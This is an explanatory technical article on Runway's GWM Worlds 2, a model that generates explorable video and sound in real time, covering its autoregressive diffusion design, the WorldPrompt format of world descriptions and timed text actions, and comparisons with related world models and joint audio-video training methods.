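# Runway's GWM Worlds 2: generating interactive video and sound in real time

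## What Runway released and the background needed to follow it

GWM Worlds 2 is an AI model that generates an explorable scene, picture and sound together, while a person uses it. Runway, an American company whose main products make video from text and images, announced it on 3 September 2026. GWM stands for General World Model. According to Runway's *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026), the output is continuous 720p video at 24 frames per second with audio at 48,000 Hz. A user first describes a place, the characters in it, the visual style and the physical rules. The user then steers by moving the camera and sending short written instructions, which Runway calls text actions. A text action can call for a sword stroke, a line of dialogue or a flood. The scene continues from each new input, so a session has no set length.

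Runway released the model as a research preview, consisting of demonstration videos, a technical description and a contact form. The announcement offers no download or public page where people can try the model. No sign of wider access had appeared by late November 2026. The announcement still had its "Research Preview" label and contact form on 25 November, and Runway's *Product Updates & Changelog* lists dozens of other models and features between 15 September and 20 November but not GWM Worlds 2.

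*GWM Worlds 2* (2026), a post on the Korean PyTorch forum, compares the model with a video game. A game engine renders 3D objects that artists made beforehand. GWM Worlds 2 has no such objects and generates the screen image itself, frame after frame. This removes the limit on what a scene can contain, but it creates two conflicting demands. The model must be fast enough to respond to a player, and it must keep the picture coherent as the session goes on.

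### How a model generates a world

Germanidis (2023), in *Introducing General World Models*, defined a world model as an AI system that forms an internal picture of an environment and uses it to work out what could happen there next. Runway's diagram of GWM Worlds 2 shows a neural network and a store of results from earlier frames, with video and audio as the output. A person could not read the model's internal picture of the environment like a map.

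A four-second shot might show a character walking up to a closed door, opening it and going through. At 24 frames per second, the shot has 96 frames. A widescreen 720p frame has 1280 × 720 pixels with three colour values each, or about 2.8 million numbers, so the whole shot has about 265 million numbers. Sound adds 2,000 samples per frame for each audio channel.

To avoid handling all those numbers directly, video models use an encoder to compress the video into latents, a much smaller numerical version, and a decoder to turn latents back into pixels. If the encoder shrank width and height eightfold (an illustrative figure, since Runway gives none), each frame of the door shot would become a grid of 160 × 90 positions. Dividing that grid into 2 × 2 patches would give 3,600 tokens, the units that the network processes. Runway's diagram has a video decoder and an audio decoder at the output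 end, which implies that GWM Worlds 2 works on latents too. The diagram also shows video, audio, text and camera tokens for every frame.

GWM Worlds 2 is a diffusion model, meaning that it starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps. In one common formulation (Runway doesn't say which it uses), training mixes a clean latent $x_0$ with random noise $\varepsilon$ in a proportion $t$ between 0 and 1:

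$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\varepsilon$$

The network receives the mixture $x_t$, the value of $t$ and a description of the scene, and learns to predict $\varepsilon - x_0$, the direction from the clean latent to the noise. To generate something new, the system starts at $t = 1$, where there is only noise, and takes small steps against the predicted direction until $t$ reaches 0. Roughly speaking, the early steps determine where the door and the character are, and the late ones fill in the grain of the wood. Every step requires a full run of the network, which is a major reason diffusion is slow.

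Inside the network, a transformer, tokens exchange information through an operation called attention. The network computes three vectors for each token: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. Token $i$ then receives a weighted sum of the values of other tokens, and the weights depend on how well its query matches their keys:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

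Here $d$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector. In the door shot, a token that covers the character's hand might put a large weight on the tokens of the door handle and almost none on those of the ceiling.

Whether a video model can respond to a player depends on which tokens $j$ that sum may include. A bidirectional model includes tokens from every frame and removes noise from all 96 frames at once, so the character's hand in frame 20 can depend on the open door in frame 60. This is good for quality, because the approach to the door and its opening take shape together. But nobody can watch frame 1 until frame 96 is ready, or change what the character does partway through. The computation also grows steeply with the shot's length. With 3,600 tokens per frame, the shot has 345,600 video tokens, and if each attends to all the others, one pass of attention compares about 119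 billion pairs. A shot twice as long needs four times as many. Runway's *How Real-Time Video Generation Is Changing Online Interaction* (2026) describes the company's own video generator, Gen-4.5, as a tool whose output is a finished artefact, and attributes the limit to architecture, because today's best generators produce the whole output at once.

An autoregressive model generates in order. Frame 20 can draw on frames 1 to 19 and on whatever the player is doing now, and on nothing later, because nothing later exists. In symbols, if $x_i$ is frame $i$, $g$ the lasting description of the world and $a_{\le i}$ the inputs so far, the probability of the whole video is a product of single steps:

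$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid g, a) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i},\, g,\, a_{\le i})$$

So the player can walk the character up to the door, hesitate and turn away, and the door stays shut. But the model can't change frames it has already shown. If it put the handle on the wrong side in frame 20, the hand in frame 48 has to reach for it there. When the door opens, the model must then generate the room behind it from the description and the frames already shown.

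Runway calls GWM Worlds 2 an autoregressive diffusion model, meaning that it combines two methods. It generates video and sound in time order, and at each step it uses diffusion to turn noise into the next piece of both. Each step draws on a lasting description with a first image, the inputs for the current frame, and recent frames. Older frames are no longer available to the model, so a room may look slightly different when a character returns to it after a long absence.

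### From a research programme to GWM Worlds 2

Runway began this work in December 2023 with the post in which Germanidis gave his definition. He wrote that earlier world models had been limited to narrow settings, such as simple video games or driving, and that a general one should cover the range of situations found in the real world. He called Gen-2, Runway's video generator at the time, a "very early and limited" example that struggled with complex camera and object motion. He said a general world model would still need consistent maps of an environment, the ability to move around and interact in it, and realistic models of how its inhabitants behave.

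That list is still a fair way to measure GWM Worlds 2. Users can move around, at least in Runway's demonstrations. Maps are only partly consistent because, as Runway concedes, long-term memory is imperfect. The inhabitants are further behind. A character can speak and gesture on instruction, but Runway says a conversation with a player may require separate software to track the situation and write the character's lines.

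Game Worlds, the first release the public could play, was much simpler. Runway (2025) opened the beta on 21 August 2025, offering interactive stories with text and images generated as the player went along, presented as either a chat or a comic. Players could invent their own game or pick a preset: a heist, a mystery, or a history lesson called *The Gallic Storm*. It had no live video, which Runway promised for later. Game Worlds belongs in this history because it dealt with the other half of the problem, which Runway described as finding new mechanics and interfaces for unscripted worlds.

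Live video arrived on 11 December 2025. Runway's *Introducing GWM-1* (2025) presented a family of autoregressive models built on Gen-4.5, which generated frame by frame in real time and accepted camera positions, robot commands and audio as controls. Runway post-trained Gen-4.5, meaning that it took the finished model and trained it further for a narrower job, and did so three times over:

- GWM Worlds turned a static scene into a space that a user could explore.
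- GWM Avatars animated a talking character from audio. Runway has since renamed it Runway Characters.
- GWM Robotics predicted what a scene would look like after a robot's actions, so that developers could test the software that controls a robot, or produce extra training data for it, without running the machine.

Runway said it was working towards a single base model for all of these. GWM Worlds 2 continues only the Worlds branch and is not that single model. The company's home page, *Building Real-World Intelligence*, still lists GWM-1 as the model behind its robotics products. Three days before GWM Worlds 2, Runway introduced Solaris, a separate model that generates software interfaces frame by frame.

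Here are the two versions of GWM Worlds side by side. WorldPrompt, in the right-hand column, is Runway's format for separating what persists in a world from what happens at particular times.

| | GWM Worlds (December 2025) | GWM Worlds 2 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Gen-4.5 | A Runway audio-video model, unnamed |
| Starting point | A static scene and a prompt | A written description with a first frame or an existing video |
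| Control | Movement through the scene, with a prompt that sets its physics | Camera movement, plus timed text actions for any subject or for the scene |
| Sound | None announced | Generated together with the picture |
| Input format | Ordinary prompt | WorldPrompt |

Sound is the most noticeable difference, but the change in control probably matters more. With the first model, a user could define a world in which the character rode a bicycle or flew, and then explore it. The Korean forum post points out that this prompt fixed the whole world once, and that users could not direct an event at a chosen subject at a chosen moment. Accounts of the first model's controls differ slightly. *Coherent, Interactive Worlds*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes users navigating by text command, while Runway's own description emphasizes movement and camera position. Neither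 mentions instructions addressed to a particular subject with a start and end time. In GWM Worlds 2, a user can have a guard open the door between the second and third seconds while the player's character keeps walking and the lights go out.

Session length is harder to compare. Runway promised an "infinite, explorable space" in December 2025, while *Coherent, Interactive Worlds* lists GWM-1's output as at most two minutes long, at 1280 × 720 pixels and 24 frames per second. Both can be true if the space has no edge but the session has a time limit. Runway says GWM Worlds 2 can generate indefinitely, but doesn't say how long the picture stays good.

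The resolution and frame rate are unchanged since GWM-1. The abstract of NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3* gives the same two figures for Google's rival model Genie 3, which could also change a world in response to text.

### What the announcement leaves out

In its announcement, Runway explains the input format and attention pattern of GWM Worlds 2 in some detail but says very little about how it made the model or how well the model performs. *Runway's WorldPrompt and the Engineering of Real-Time Worlds* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reports that Runway also discussed the architecture on Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers. Details noted below as missing from the announcement may therefore be available elsewhere.

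The announcement describes the base model only as "our foundational audio-video generation model." Gen-4.5 is a reasonable guess, because GWM-1 used it and Runway gave it native audio in December 2025, but that was nine months earlier and the company could well have built on something newer. The announcement gives no parameter count for the base model or for GWM Worlds 2.

Runway shows only one example from its training data, a clip of a street sweeper giving directions to a woman in a green trench coat. The clip's description marks every gesture and spoken line on a timeline. Runway doesn't say how many such clips it has, where the footage came from, or whether people or software wrote the descriptions.

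Runway also doesn't name the processor the model runs on, give its running cost or list a price. The hardware matters because a model that needs several expensive processors for each player would cost much more to run than one that needs a single chip, even if the two looked identical on screen.

Frame rate doesn't determine response latency, the delay between an input and its visible effect. At 24 frames per second, a new frame appears about every 42 milliseconds, but a door may take longer than that to start opening after the player presses a key. The system may work on several frames at a time or hold finished ones in a queue, and the network connection adds its own delay. Runway says that text actions take effect immediately but gives no measurement. It has published timings for a sister model, Runway Characters. The summary of that model in Runway's *Research Papers* gives an effective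 37 milliseconds of model time per frame, and 1.75 seconds on the server between the moment a user stops speaking and the moment the character starts to respond. That response delay is more than forty times the frame time, so even if the frame time for GWM Worlds 2 were known, readers could infer little from it about how responsive the controls feel.

Runway released no benchmark scores. It doesn't report picture quality over time, how often the model carries out text actions correctly, or how the model compares with the first GWM Worlds or a competitor. The evidence consists of clips that Runway selected. Some of them don't show live play with improvised input, because Runway wrote the actions in advance for part of the real-time section. It says this method currently gives better quality than the live demo.

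## Describing a world so that a model can run it

Runway's input format, WorldPrompt, separates lasting facts about a world from the events that happen in it. An ordinary video prompt mixes the two. For example, "A woman asks a street sweeper for directions" describes a street and two people, who are there for the whole clip, and a question that takes a couple of seconds. Mixing them does no harm in a short clip with a fixed ending, but in a session with no set length, the model needs the lasting facts at every frame and each event only while it is happening.

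### What goes into a WorldPrompt

The lasting part consists of a text, which Runway calls the genesis prompt, and an image. The text starts with the scene, which covers the place and its layout, the materials, the lighting and the background sound. It then describes each subject, meaning anyone or anything that can take part in events. It ends with the laws, which Runway defines as "reusable conventions that govern behavior". These range from gravity and collisions to what a character can do and where the camera sits. The image is the first frame of the video, and it specifies many details that the text leaves out, such as the exact green of a coat.

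A law in a WorldPrompt is only a sentence. A game engine calculates gravity for every falling object, whereas a WorldPrompt describes gravity in text, and the effect of that text depends on what the model has learned from video about things that fall. This can work well for familiar cases. For example, Runway says that in GWM-1 a character on a bike stays on the ground.

The timed part is the event stream, which has two kinds of input. A text action is a free-form description with a start and end time, addressed to one of the subjects or to the scene itself. It can describe a movement, a gesture, the handling of an object, a sound or a line of speech, and several text actions can run at once. The camera input gives numerical values for the viewpoint's translation (how it moves) and rotation (how it turns) in every frame.

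The street-sweeper clip from Runway's training data uses all of these parts. The scene is a pavement after rain, with brick buildings, potted bushes and yellow leaves on the wet ground. One subject is a sweeper in an orange high-visibility vest, standing on the left with a broom and dustpan. The other is a woman with a ponytail and a green trench coat. Both descriptions specify a voice. Under the law, gravity works as it does on Earth, so the leaves lie flat, and the camera follows the woman in third person. In the event stream, the woman says "Excuse me", the sweeper tells her to head straight on and points the way, and she thanks him and walks off. He sweeps leaves before and after pointing. Each gesture and spoken line is a separate action, so the sweeper can talk and point at the same time.

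### Working out the inputs for one frame

Runway draws the sweeper's actions as bars on a timeline without printing their start and end times. An invented world with exact times makes it easier to see what the model receives at a given moment:

- Scene: an old greenhouse at dusk, with an iron frame, a gravel path, potted lemon trees and one hanging lamp. Rain taps on the glass.
- Subjects: the gardener, a grey-haired woman with a blue apron, a metal watering can and a low voice; and the cat, which is ginger with a white chest.
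- Laws: gravity works as on Earth. Solid objects block movement. The camera starts behind the gardener at shoulder height.
- First frame: the gardener stands beside a lemon tree, the cat is asleep on a bench, and the door is shut.

The event stream has three text actions. If frame 0 is the first frame, frame $n$ appears $n/24$ seconds into the session, which gives the last column.

| Addressed to | Text action | Start | End | Frames |
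|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gardener | Waters the nearest lemon tree | 0.5 s | 3.0 s | 12–71 |
| The scene | A gust blows the door open and the lamp swings | 2.0 s | 4.0 s | 48–95 |
| The cat | Jumps off the bench and runs behind the pots | 2.75 s | 4.25 s | 66–101 |

From frame 48, the player also turns the camera right at 30 degrees per second and moves it forward at 0.6 metres per second.

Frame 60 appears at 2.5 seconds. The watering and the gust are both under way, so both text actions apply. The cat's jump starts six frames later and doesn't apply yet. The camera input for this frame is a turn of 30/24 = 1.25 degrees and a forward movement of 0.6/24 = 0.025 metres. The model also receives the whole genesis prompt, the first frame and the recent frames it has generated. The cat should therefore still be asleep on its bench, although no current action mentions it. All three actions overlap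 only in frames 66 to 71, a quarter of a second.

After frame 95, the event stream contains nothing about the door. It stays open only because recent frames show it open. Once the model can no longer access those frames, the only remaining evidence about the door is the first frame, where it is shut. WorldPrompt has no separate place to record that an event has permanently changed the world. A harness, Runway's term for outside software that tracks the state of the world, could supply this information by sending a new scene action such as "the door stands open".

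The frame numbers in the table may be more exact than the model's timing, because many video models merge several frames into each latent. *Hy-Nomas* (2026), Tencent's report on an open world model with a similar input format, describes an encoder that compresses time fourfold. With that grouping, frame 60 would share a latent with frames 57 to 59. The cat's jump at frame 66 would fall within the group from 65 to 68, so it might begin a frame early or a couple of frames late. Runway doesn't say whether a "frame" in its description of the model is a single video frame or a latent that covers several.

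Timestamps alone also don't ensure that a model generates actions at the right time. Tencent's team trained its model on descriptions that divide a video into segments and list the subjects, each with an identifier, and their actions, each with a start and an end. In early training, every video token in a segment could use the text of every action in that segment, and the model sometimes generated the actions in the wrong order. Later segments could also use the text of old actions, and the model sometimes repeated them. The team then restricted attention so that video tokens inside an action's time window could use only that action's text and the description of the setting, and later segments could no longer use the action's text. According to *Hy-Nomas*, this substantially reduced both errors.

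Runway's model takes in only the text actions that span the current frame, which should help in the same way. But Runway says each frame also draws on the tokens of recent frames, including text tokens, so the model may still be able to draw on the words "waters the nearest lemon tree" for a while after frame 71. Runway doesn't report whether its model ever repeats a finished action.

Unlike WorldPrompt, Tencent's format does not allow actions to overlap. In the greenhouse scene, the gust could be described as part of the setting, where Tencent's format puts changes to the surroundings, but the cat would have to stay on its bench until the gardener had finished watering.

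### The same split in mathematical form

Alibaba's Wan team published a formal version of this idea in July 2026. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Video = World + Event Stream*, treat any video as a lasting world plus a stream of events. They write the world as a record $W$, a collection of fields $w_j$:

$$W = \{w_j\}_{j \in \mathcal{S}(W)}$$

$\mathcal{S}(W)$ is the list of fields that a particular clip needs. For the greenhouse, these could be the environment, the background sound, the gardener and the cat. An event has three parts:

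$$e_k = (\tau_k, c_k, d_k)$$

Here $\tau_k$ is the interval during which the event is active, $c_k$ is a character from the world's character set $\mathcal{C}(W)$, and $d_k$ is a free-form description. The symbol $\varnothing$ marks an event that belongs to no character. The watering is ([0.5, 3.0), gardener, "waters the nearest lemon tree"), and the gust is ([2.0, 4.0), $\varnothing$, "a gust blows the door open and the lamp swings"). Overlapping changes become separate records. The events that apply at 2.5 seconds are those whose interval $\tau_k$ contains 2.5.

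In slightly different notation, the third formula describes how the video unfolds over time:

$$p(s_1,\dots,s_K \mid W, u_1,\dots,u_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} p(s_k \mid s_1,\dots,s_{k-1},\, u_1,\dots,u_k,\, W)$$

Here $s_k$ is everything the model produces in the $k$-th short slice of time, including words, sound and picture, and $K$ is the number of slices. The input $u$, such as a user's speech, drives the stream. GWM Worlds 2 generates in the same autoregressive order.

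Both formats put the subjects, including their looks and voices, in the part of the description that persists. Both treat speech as an event and allow events to overlap or to belong to the surroundings. Neither publication mentions the other.

GWM Worlds 2 and Alibaba's Wan-Streamer v0.3 differ most in where events come from. In GWM Worlds 2, a player, a script or a harness has to supply them as input. Wan-Streamer generates a character that holds a conversation, and the character's events are part of its output. If a user asks the character about the cat, the model writes the reply, together with a stage direction such as "(glances at the bench)", and then generates matching sound and video.

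The two formats also differ in smaller ways. Alibaba's team describes camera motion in words, as one more kind of event, whereas WorldPrompt uses its stream of numbers. WorldPrompt has set places for laws and a first frame. Alibaba's list of common fields includes neither, though its format lets the fields vary from clip to clip. Huang and colleagues suggest that the same formulation could also be used to explore worlds or control robots, but they tested it only on conversation.

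### Free text, keys and learned codes

Free text is one way to control what happens in a world model. Many interactive models take key presses, and others use action codes that a network has learned from video.

Keys are the most familiar form of control. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) gives the example of Oasis, which generates a playable world resembling Minecraft from keyboard and mouse input. The model in *Yume1.5* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2025) has nine movement options: forward, back, left, right, the four diagonals and standing still. A similar list covers turning and tilting the camera. Each option is a fixed sentence, so the system can encode it once and reuse the result. This is fast and leaves little doubt about what the player wants, but the options don't cover events such as watering a lemon tree, so Yume1.5 uses a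 separate text description for those.

A plain key press also says nothing about how far or how fast to move. *Zing-0.5* (2026), a report from the company SeedLeap on its own world model, deals with this by giving each key a strength. The input for one step between frames is a list of eight numbers:

$$a_t = (a_t^{W}, a_t^{A}, a_t^{S}, a_t^{D}, a_t^{I}, a_t^{J}, a_t^{K}, a_t^{L})$$

The first four control movement and the last four control the view. Setting W to 0.5 requests slower forward motion than setting it to 1.0, but doesn't specify a distance in metres. Players can also send text instructions while they steer. In one recorded session, a player drove a sled through snow and had the rider cheer and open an umbrella. That session is SeedLeap's evidence for combining keys with text, since the benchmark scores it highlights cover only navigation.

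SeedLeap avoided the kind of camera input that WorldPrompt uses for two reasons. Software has to estimate camera positions from ordinary video, and its mistakes can destabilize training. The camera positions given to the model can also stop matching the picture. If a text action makes the gardener fall and the camera behind her drops too, a program that calculates camera positions from key presses would still place the camera at shoulder height, and its next instruction would not match what is on the screen. According to *Zing-0.5*, such errors can build up over a long session until the picture is no longer coherent.

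Tencent's team made the opposite choice because continuous camera numbers give finer control over direction, speed and scale. Its model receives the change in camera position from one frame to the next, calculated within each segment without using camera positions from earlier ones. That should limit the errors when the numbers don't match the picture. Runway doesn't say whether its camera numbers are changes like these or positions in a fixed coordinate system. If they are positions, SeedLeap's objection is stronger.

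Most video comes without any record of what anyone pressed or intended, and learned codes are meant to work around that. *OneLA* (2026), from Alibaba's mapping division and Tsinghua University, describes a network that takes two video frames and summarizes the change between them in 32 numbers. A second network rebuilds the later frame from the earlier one and those numbers. Because 32 numbers can't hold a whole picture, the first network has to use them mainly to record what changed. The researchers trained the system on 1.79 million clips of games, driving, robots and other activities, without action labels.

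However, the numbers have no assigned meaning. Some of the 32 track particular actions, but none is labelled "forward", so a player's W key does nothing until someone connects it to the codes. OneLA does this with small additional networks, which the researchers trained on labelled recordings. The codes can also mix up causes. If the gardener steps forward while the lamp swings, both changes appear in the same pair of frames, so a code for the step may include some of the swing.

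How well the codes separate actions depends on the type of video. The researchers trained a simple classifier to name the action from the code alone and scored it on macro-F1, which counts every type of action equally and has a maximum of 100. It scored 88 on a set of driving videos, 67 on games and 55 on a set of robot recordings. On games, using only one of the 32 numbers for each action gave almost the same score, 65. More varied video may need more flexible codes. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) reports that continuous codes captured the complexity of actions in ordinary video, while the common method of choosing from a fixed set of codes did not. With a controller trained to translate known actions into codes, the paper's model solved planning tasks about as well as models trained with action labels.

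Free text can express the most, but it is loose about space. "Points forward" specifies neither the arm nor the angle. The words also have to affect the right part of the picture, or the cat may end up with the gardener's apron. Wang, Ouvang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldDirector*, handle both problems with boxes. A large language model plans a path through 3D space for each moving object, and the system converts the path into a box on the screen for every frame. Each object has its own text prompt, and attention between that text and the video tokens inside the object's box gets a bonus $b_{ij}$:

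$$w_{ij} \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + b_{ij}\right)$$

This makes the word "apron" more likely to affect the gardener's part of the image. But someone has to plan the paths, and the training clips need a box around every moving object. Runway says that users address an action to a subject, but doesn't say how the model connects that subject to a region of the picture.

Text also needs its own labelled data. For the events in Yume1.5, Mao and colleagues had volunteers write descriptions, generated 10,000 clips from them, and kept the 4,000 that passed a manual check. WorldPrompt requires more detailed labels, with a start, an end and an addressee for every action in a clip.

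| Interface | What it can express | Precision | Labelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | Almost anything a user can put into words | Loose on distance, angle and contact | Clips with timed descriptions of who does what |
| Keys | A fixed list, mostly movement and view | Clear direction; strengths add relative speed | Recorded key presses, or labels inferred from camera motion |
| Camera numbers | The viewpoint only | A set movement and turn for each frame | Clips with estimated camera paths |
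| Learned codes | Changes that occur in the training videos | Detailed, but without names | None to learn the codes; labelled recordings to connect controls |

GWM Worlds 2 combines free text for events with numbers for the camera. The keys in its live demo only send prewritten text actions.

### Where the description runs out

Runway doesn't describe any component that checks a WorldPrompt for gaps or contradictions. The model uses what it learned in training to fill in whatever the text doesn't specify.

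Suppose the greenhouse had the law "the plants respond to people's moods". When the gardener laughs, the lemon trees might flower, lean towards her or glow, and any of these would fit the law. Their response could also change from one laugh to the next. "When someone laughs, the nearest plant opens white flowers" allows much less variation. The result still depends on the model, which has probably been trained on far more video of bicycles staying on the ground than of plants reacting to laughter.

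If a player introduces a character who isn't listed among the subjects, for example with the scene action "a postman comes in", the model has to invent his face, uniform and voice. These stay the same while he appears in recent frames, but if he leaves and comes back much later, the model has no description to restore him from and may generate a different postman. Listing him among the subjects would help with the uniform, but much less with the face, because words rarely describe a face precisely. Runway says the model accepts no reference images beyond the first frame or an opening video, so it has only text to work from for a character who appears in neither.

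Actions can also contradict each other. A player might tell the gardener to water the tree and, during the same two seconds, to sit with both hands in her lap. WorldPrompt, as Runway describes it, has no order of priority, so she might finish watering and then sit down, sit down with the can still in her hand, or do some blend of the two. An action can also contradict a law, such as when the cat floats up to the lamp under Earth gravity. The model can learn little about handling these conflicts from training examples like the street sweeper's, because their laws and actions describe the same real footage and so never conflict.

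*OneLA* points out that a forward command may produce no motion when an obstacle is in the way. If the player sends "the gardener walks forward" while she is facing the glass wall, she should stay where she is. A viewer couldn't tell whether the wall had stopped her or the model had failed to apply the command.

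## Training a model to produce matching picture and sound

Runway says only that it finetuned its existing audio-video model (trained it further) on the WorldPrompt format. To show that this worked, it presents a generated clip with a question about the day's catch, an answer ("Better than yesterday") and the cleaning of a fish, each with its own bar on the timeline. At this point the model still generated whole clips at once and was too slow for live play. Runway doesn't disclose the training objective. Other teams have published how they trained comparable models, but Runway's method may differ in some ways.

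### One model, two kinds of latent

Video and sound are very different kinds of data, so joint models usually compress them separately. *MOVA* (2026), a report from the SII-OpenMOSS team on its open model, describes one encoder for video and another for 48 kHz sound. A separate transformer then processes each kind of latent, with 14 billion active parameters for video and 1.3 billion for sound. A connecting component lets the video and sound tokens exchange information through attention.

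For this to work, the two kinds of token need a common clock. Suppose that the video encoder produces 6 latents per second and the audio encoder 50 (both figures are illustrative). A footstep two seconds into the clip falls at video latent 12 and audio latent 100. If the model went by position numbers alone, it would match video latent 12 with audio latent 12, from the first quarter of a second. MOVA therefore rescales the video positions:

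$$p_v(i) = \frac{f_a}{f_v}\,i, \qquad p_a(j) = j$$

Here $i$ and $j$ are the indices of the video and audio latents, and $f_v$ and $f_a$ are the numbers of video and audio latents per second. Video latent 12 moves to position 12 × 50/6 = 100, next to the sound of the footstep.

*JoVA* (2025) describes a simpler design that has no connecting component and applies a single attention operation to all video and audio tokens. Runway's diagram of GWM Worlds 2 looks closer to this design, because it shows each frame's video, audio and text tokens in one sequence.

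The usual training objective is flow matching, which applies the noise-mixing formula for diffusion models to both latents:

$$x^v_t = (1-t)\,x^v + t\,\varepsilon^v, \qquad x^a_t = (1-t)\,x^a + t\,\varepsilon^a$$

The network receives both mixtures and makes two predictions, and training reduces their combined error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\lambda_v\big\|\hat u^v_\theta(x^v_t, x^a_t, t, c) - (\varepsilon^v - x^v)\big\|^2 + \lambda_a\big\|\hat u^a_\theta(x^v_t, x^a_t, t, c) - (\varepsilon^a - x^a)\big\|^2\Big]$$

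The symbols mean the following:

- $x^v$ and $x^a$ are the clean video and audio latents of a training clip.
- $\varepsilon^v$ and $\varepsilon^a$ are random noise of the same sizes.
- $t$ is the noise level, from 0 (clean) to 1 (only noise).
- $c$ is the condition, such as a text and a first image.
- $\hat u^v_\theta$ and $\hat u^a_\theta$ are the network's predictions for video and audio, and $\theta$ stands for its parameters.
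- $\lambda_v$ and $\lambda_a$ set how much each error counts.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over clips, noise samples and noise levels.

Suppose one number in the audio latent has a clean value of 0.8, the noise is −0.2 and $t$ is 0.25. The mixture is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × (−0.2) = 0.55, and the correct prediction is −0.2 − 0.8 = −1. A prediction of −0.9 would add 0.01 to the audio error.

The model learns to synchronize picture and sound without a loss term for synchronization, because each prediction can use both the noisy video and the noisy audio. If a foot is faintly visible touching the ground in the noisy video, the network can use that to predict the thud more accurately. A faint thud in the noisy audio can likewise help it predict the foot's contact with the ground. MOVA's team encouraged this by removing the text from half of the examples in the first phase of joint training, so that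 the video and audio halves of the model had to rely more on each other.

The loss above uses the same $t$ for both latents, but MOVA's team drew a separate noise level for each during training because the sound's tone quality was sensitive to the noise schedule. Some training examples therefore pair a nearly clean picture with very noisy sound, which is close to the task of adding sound to a finished video.

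### Whether joint generation improves the match

The alternative to joint generation is a cascade, in which one model makes the video and a second adds the sound. According to *MAVIN* (Liu, 2026), cascades accumulate errors between video and sound and synchronize them weakly. To add the sound of a footstep, the second model has to infer from the finished video when the foot lands. If long grass hides the foot, the timing is uncertain, and the model can't change the video to fit the sound. A joint model denoises the video and sound together, so each can still adjust to the other.

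If a system generates video first, a speaker's mouth movements limit which words can fit. Runway's Characters model starts from audio instead. That suits a talking portrait, but for a world with footsteps, rain and several speakers, a system would have to produce the whole soundtrack before the video.

The measurements are less favourable to joint generation than this reasoning suggests. MOVA's team compared its model with a cascade of the video generator Wan2.1 and the sound generator MMAudio, and with two other joint models, LTX-2 and Ovi:

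| System | Timing error (lower is better) | Match in meaning (higher is better) | Speaker errors (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1 + MMAudio (cascade) | 0.260 | 0.317 | No intelligible speech |
| MOVA, 360p | 0.475 | 0.286 | 0.177 |
| MOVA, 360p, with extra guidance | 0.351 | 0.315 | 0.247 |
| LTX-2 | 0.451 | 0.213 | 0.220 |
| Ovi | 0.515 | 0.190 | 0.436 |

The cascade had the best timing, but the score may favour it. A network called Synchformer calculates the score, and *OmniVAE* (2026) notes that MMAudio takes features derived from Synchformer as input, although MOVA's team also used Synchformer to select training clips. The systems also use different video models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of generating sound and picture together. The joint models' clearest advantage here is that they can produce speech.

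In *Beyond Co-Generation*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the connection between sound and picture more directly by blocking attention between audio and video tokens during generation in four joint models. The match in meaning fell substantially in LTX-2 and LTX-2.3, slightly in JavisDiT and hardly at all in JavisDiT++. JavisDiT++ runs sound and picture through a single transformer, so sharing a network evidently doesn't guarantee that a model uses either to shape the other.

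The same team also varied how much the prompt specified. With "A person is playing a guitar", each half of the model can get the instrument from the text. With "A person is playing a musical instrument", the two halves have to coordinate to produce the same one. The researchers generated 100 clips per prompt and used separate classifiers to identify the instrument in the picture and in the sound. For the vaguest prompts, the instruments matched hardly more often in most models' clips than in random pairings of pictures and sounds from different clips. In one longer test prompt, "farm animals" produced a picture of cattle with the sound of clucking chickens.

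This is a good reason to describe both how a subject looks and how it sounds, as WorldPrompt does when it gives each subject a voice. A text action such as "an animal calls from behind the wall" leaves more room for a mismatch than "a cow moos behind the wall". Jung and colleagues tested whether sounds matched the picture in meaning, not in timing, so a model that made cattle cluck could do badly in their test and still time the clucks to the cattle's mouth movements.

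Jung and colleagues trained LTX-2.3 further to bring its internal video and audio features closer to those of existing networks that recognize video content and sounds. When only the sound prompt named the instrument, animal or speaker, the picture then matched it 47% as often as when both prompts named it, up from 26% before the extra training. When only the picture prompt named it, the figure for the sound rose from 70% to 75%. The model is apparently better at fitting a sound to a picture than a picture to a sound.

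Developers normally train the video and audio encoders separately, so the generator has to learn from scratch which sounds go with which images. *OmniVAE* proposes aligning the two encoders' latents before training the generator.

### Turning ordinary video into labelled worlds

A recording contains picture and sound but no genesis prompt or event stream, so a person, or more often another AI model, has to reconstruct those.

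MOVA's pipeline first divides footage into clips of about eight seconds, then checks picture quality, sound quality, timing and whether the sound fits the image. About 26% of the original footage, by duration, passes. The timing check matters because a model trained on clips with delayed sound would learn to produce the same delay.

The next task is to separate the lasting context from the events. *EchoWM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model that generates 720p video with sound and lets users steer the camera. For each training clip, the AI models Qwen3-Omni and Gemini-3-Pro process the video and sound and fill in a set of fields. Four describe the lasting context: the scene, visual style, viewpoint and main subject. Three more cover events, speech and other sounds. For a clip of someone in a blue apron watering plants in a greenhouse, the apron would go under the main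 subject and the watering under events. If the description of the apron also mentioned watering, the video model might learn that people in blue aprons are always watering something.

Each event then needs a label for when it happens and who or what performs it. Liu observes that most joint models assume one continuous event under a single overall prompt, which gives them little training on separate actions. EchoWM's event field puts events in order, but Zhang and colleagues don't describe start and end times for them. The labels in Alibaba's *Video = World + Event Stream* include both the timing and the performer, but the paper's two printed examples have only one character each, so they don't show how well the labels separate several people.

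Speech is particularly easy to attribute to the wrong person. When the annotating models can identify the source, EchoWM's labels record whether a line comes from a visible speaker, someone off screen or a player commenting on a game. Without that distinction, the labels could attribute a player's remark to the horse rider on screen. MOVA's pipeline uses separate models to describe the picture and the sound, then a language model merges the two descriptions and checks them for conflicts. The language model receives only the descriptions, not the clip, so it has to infer who spoke from the text.

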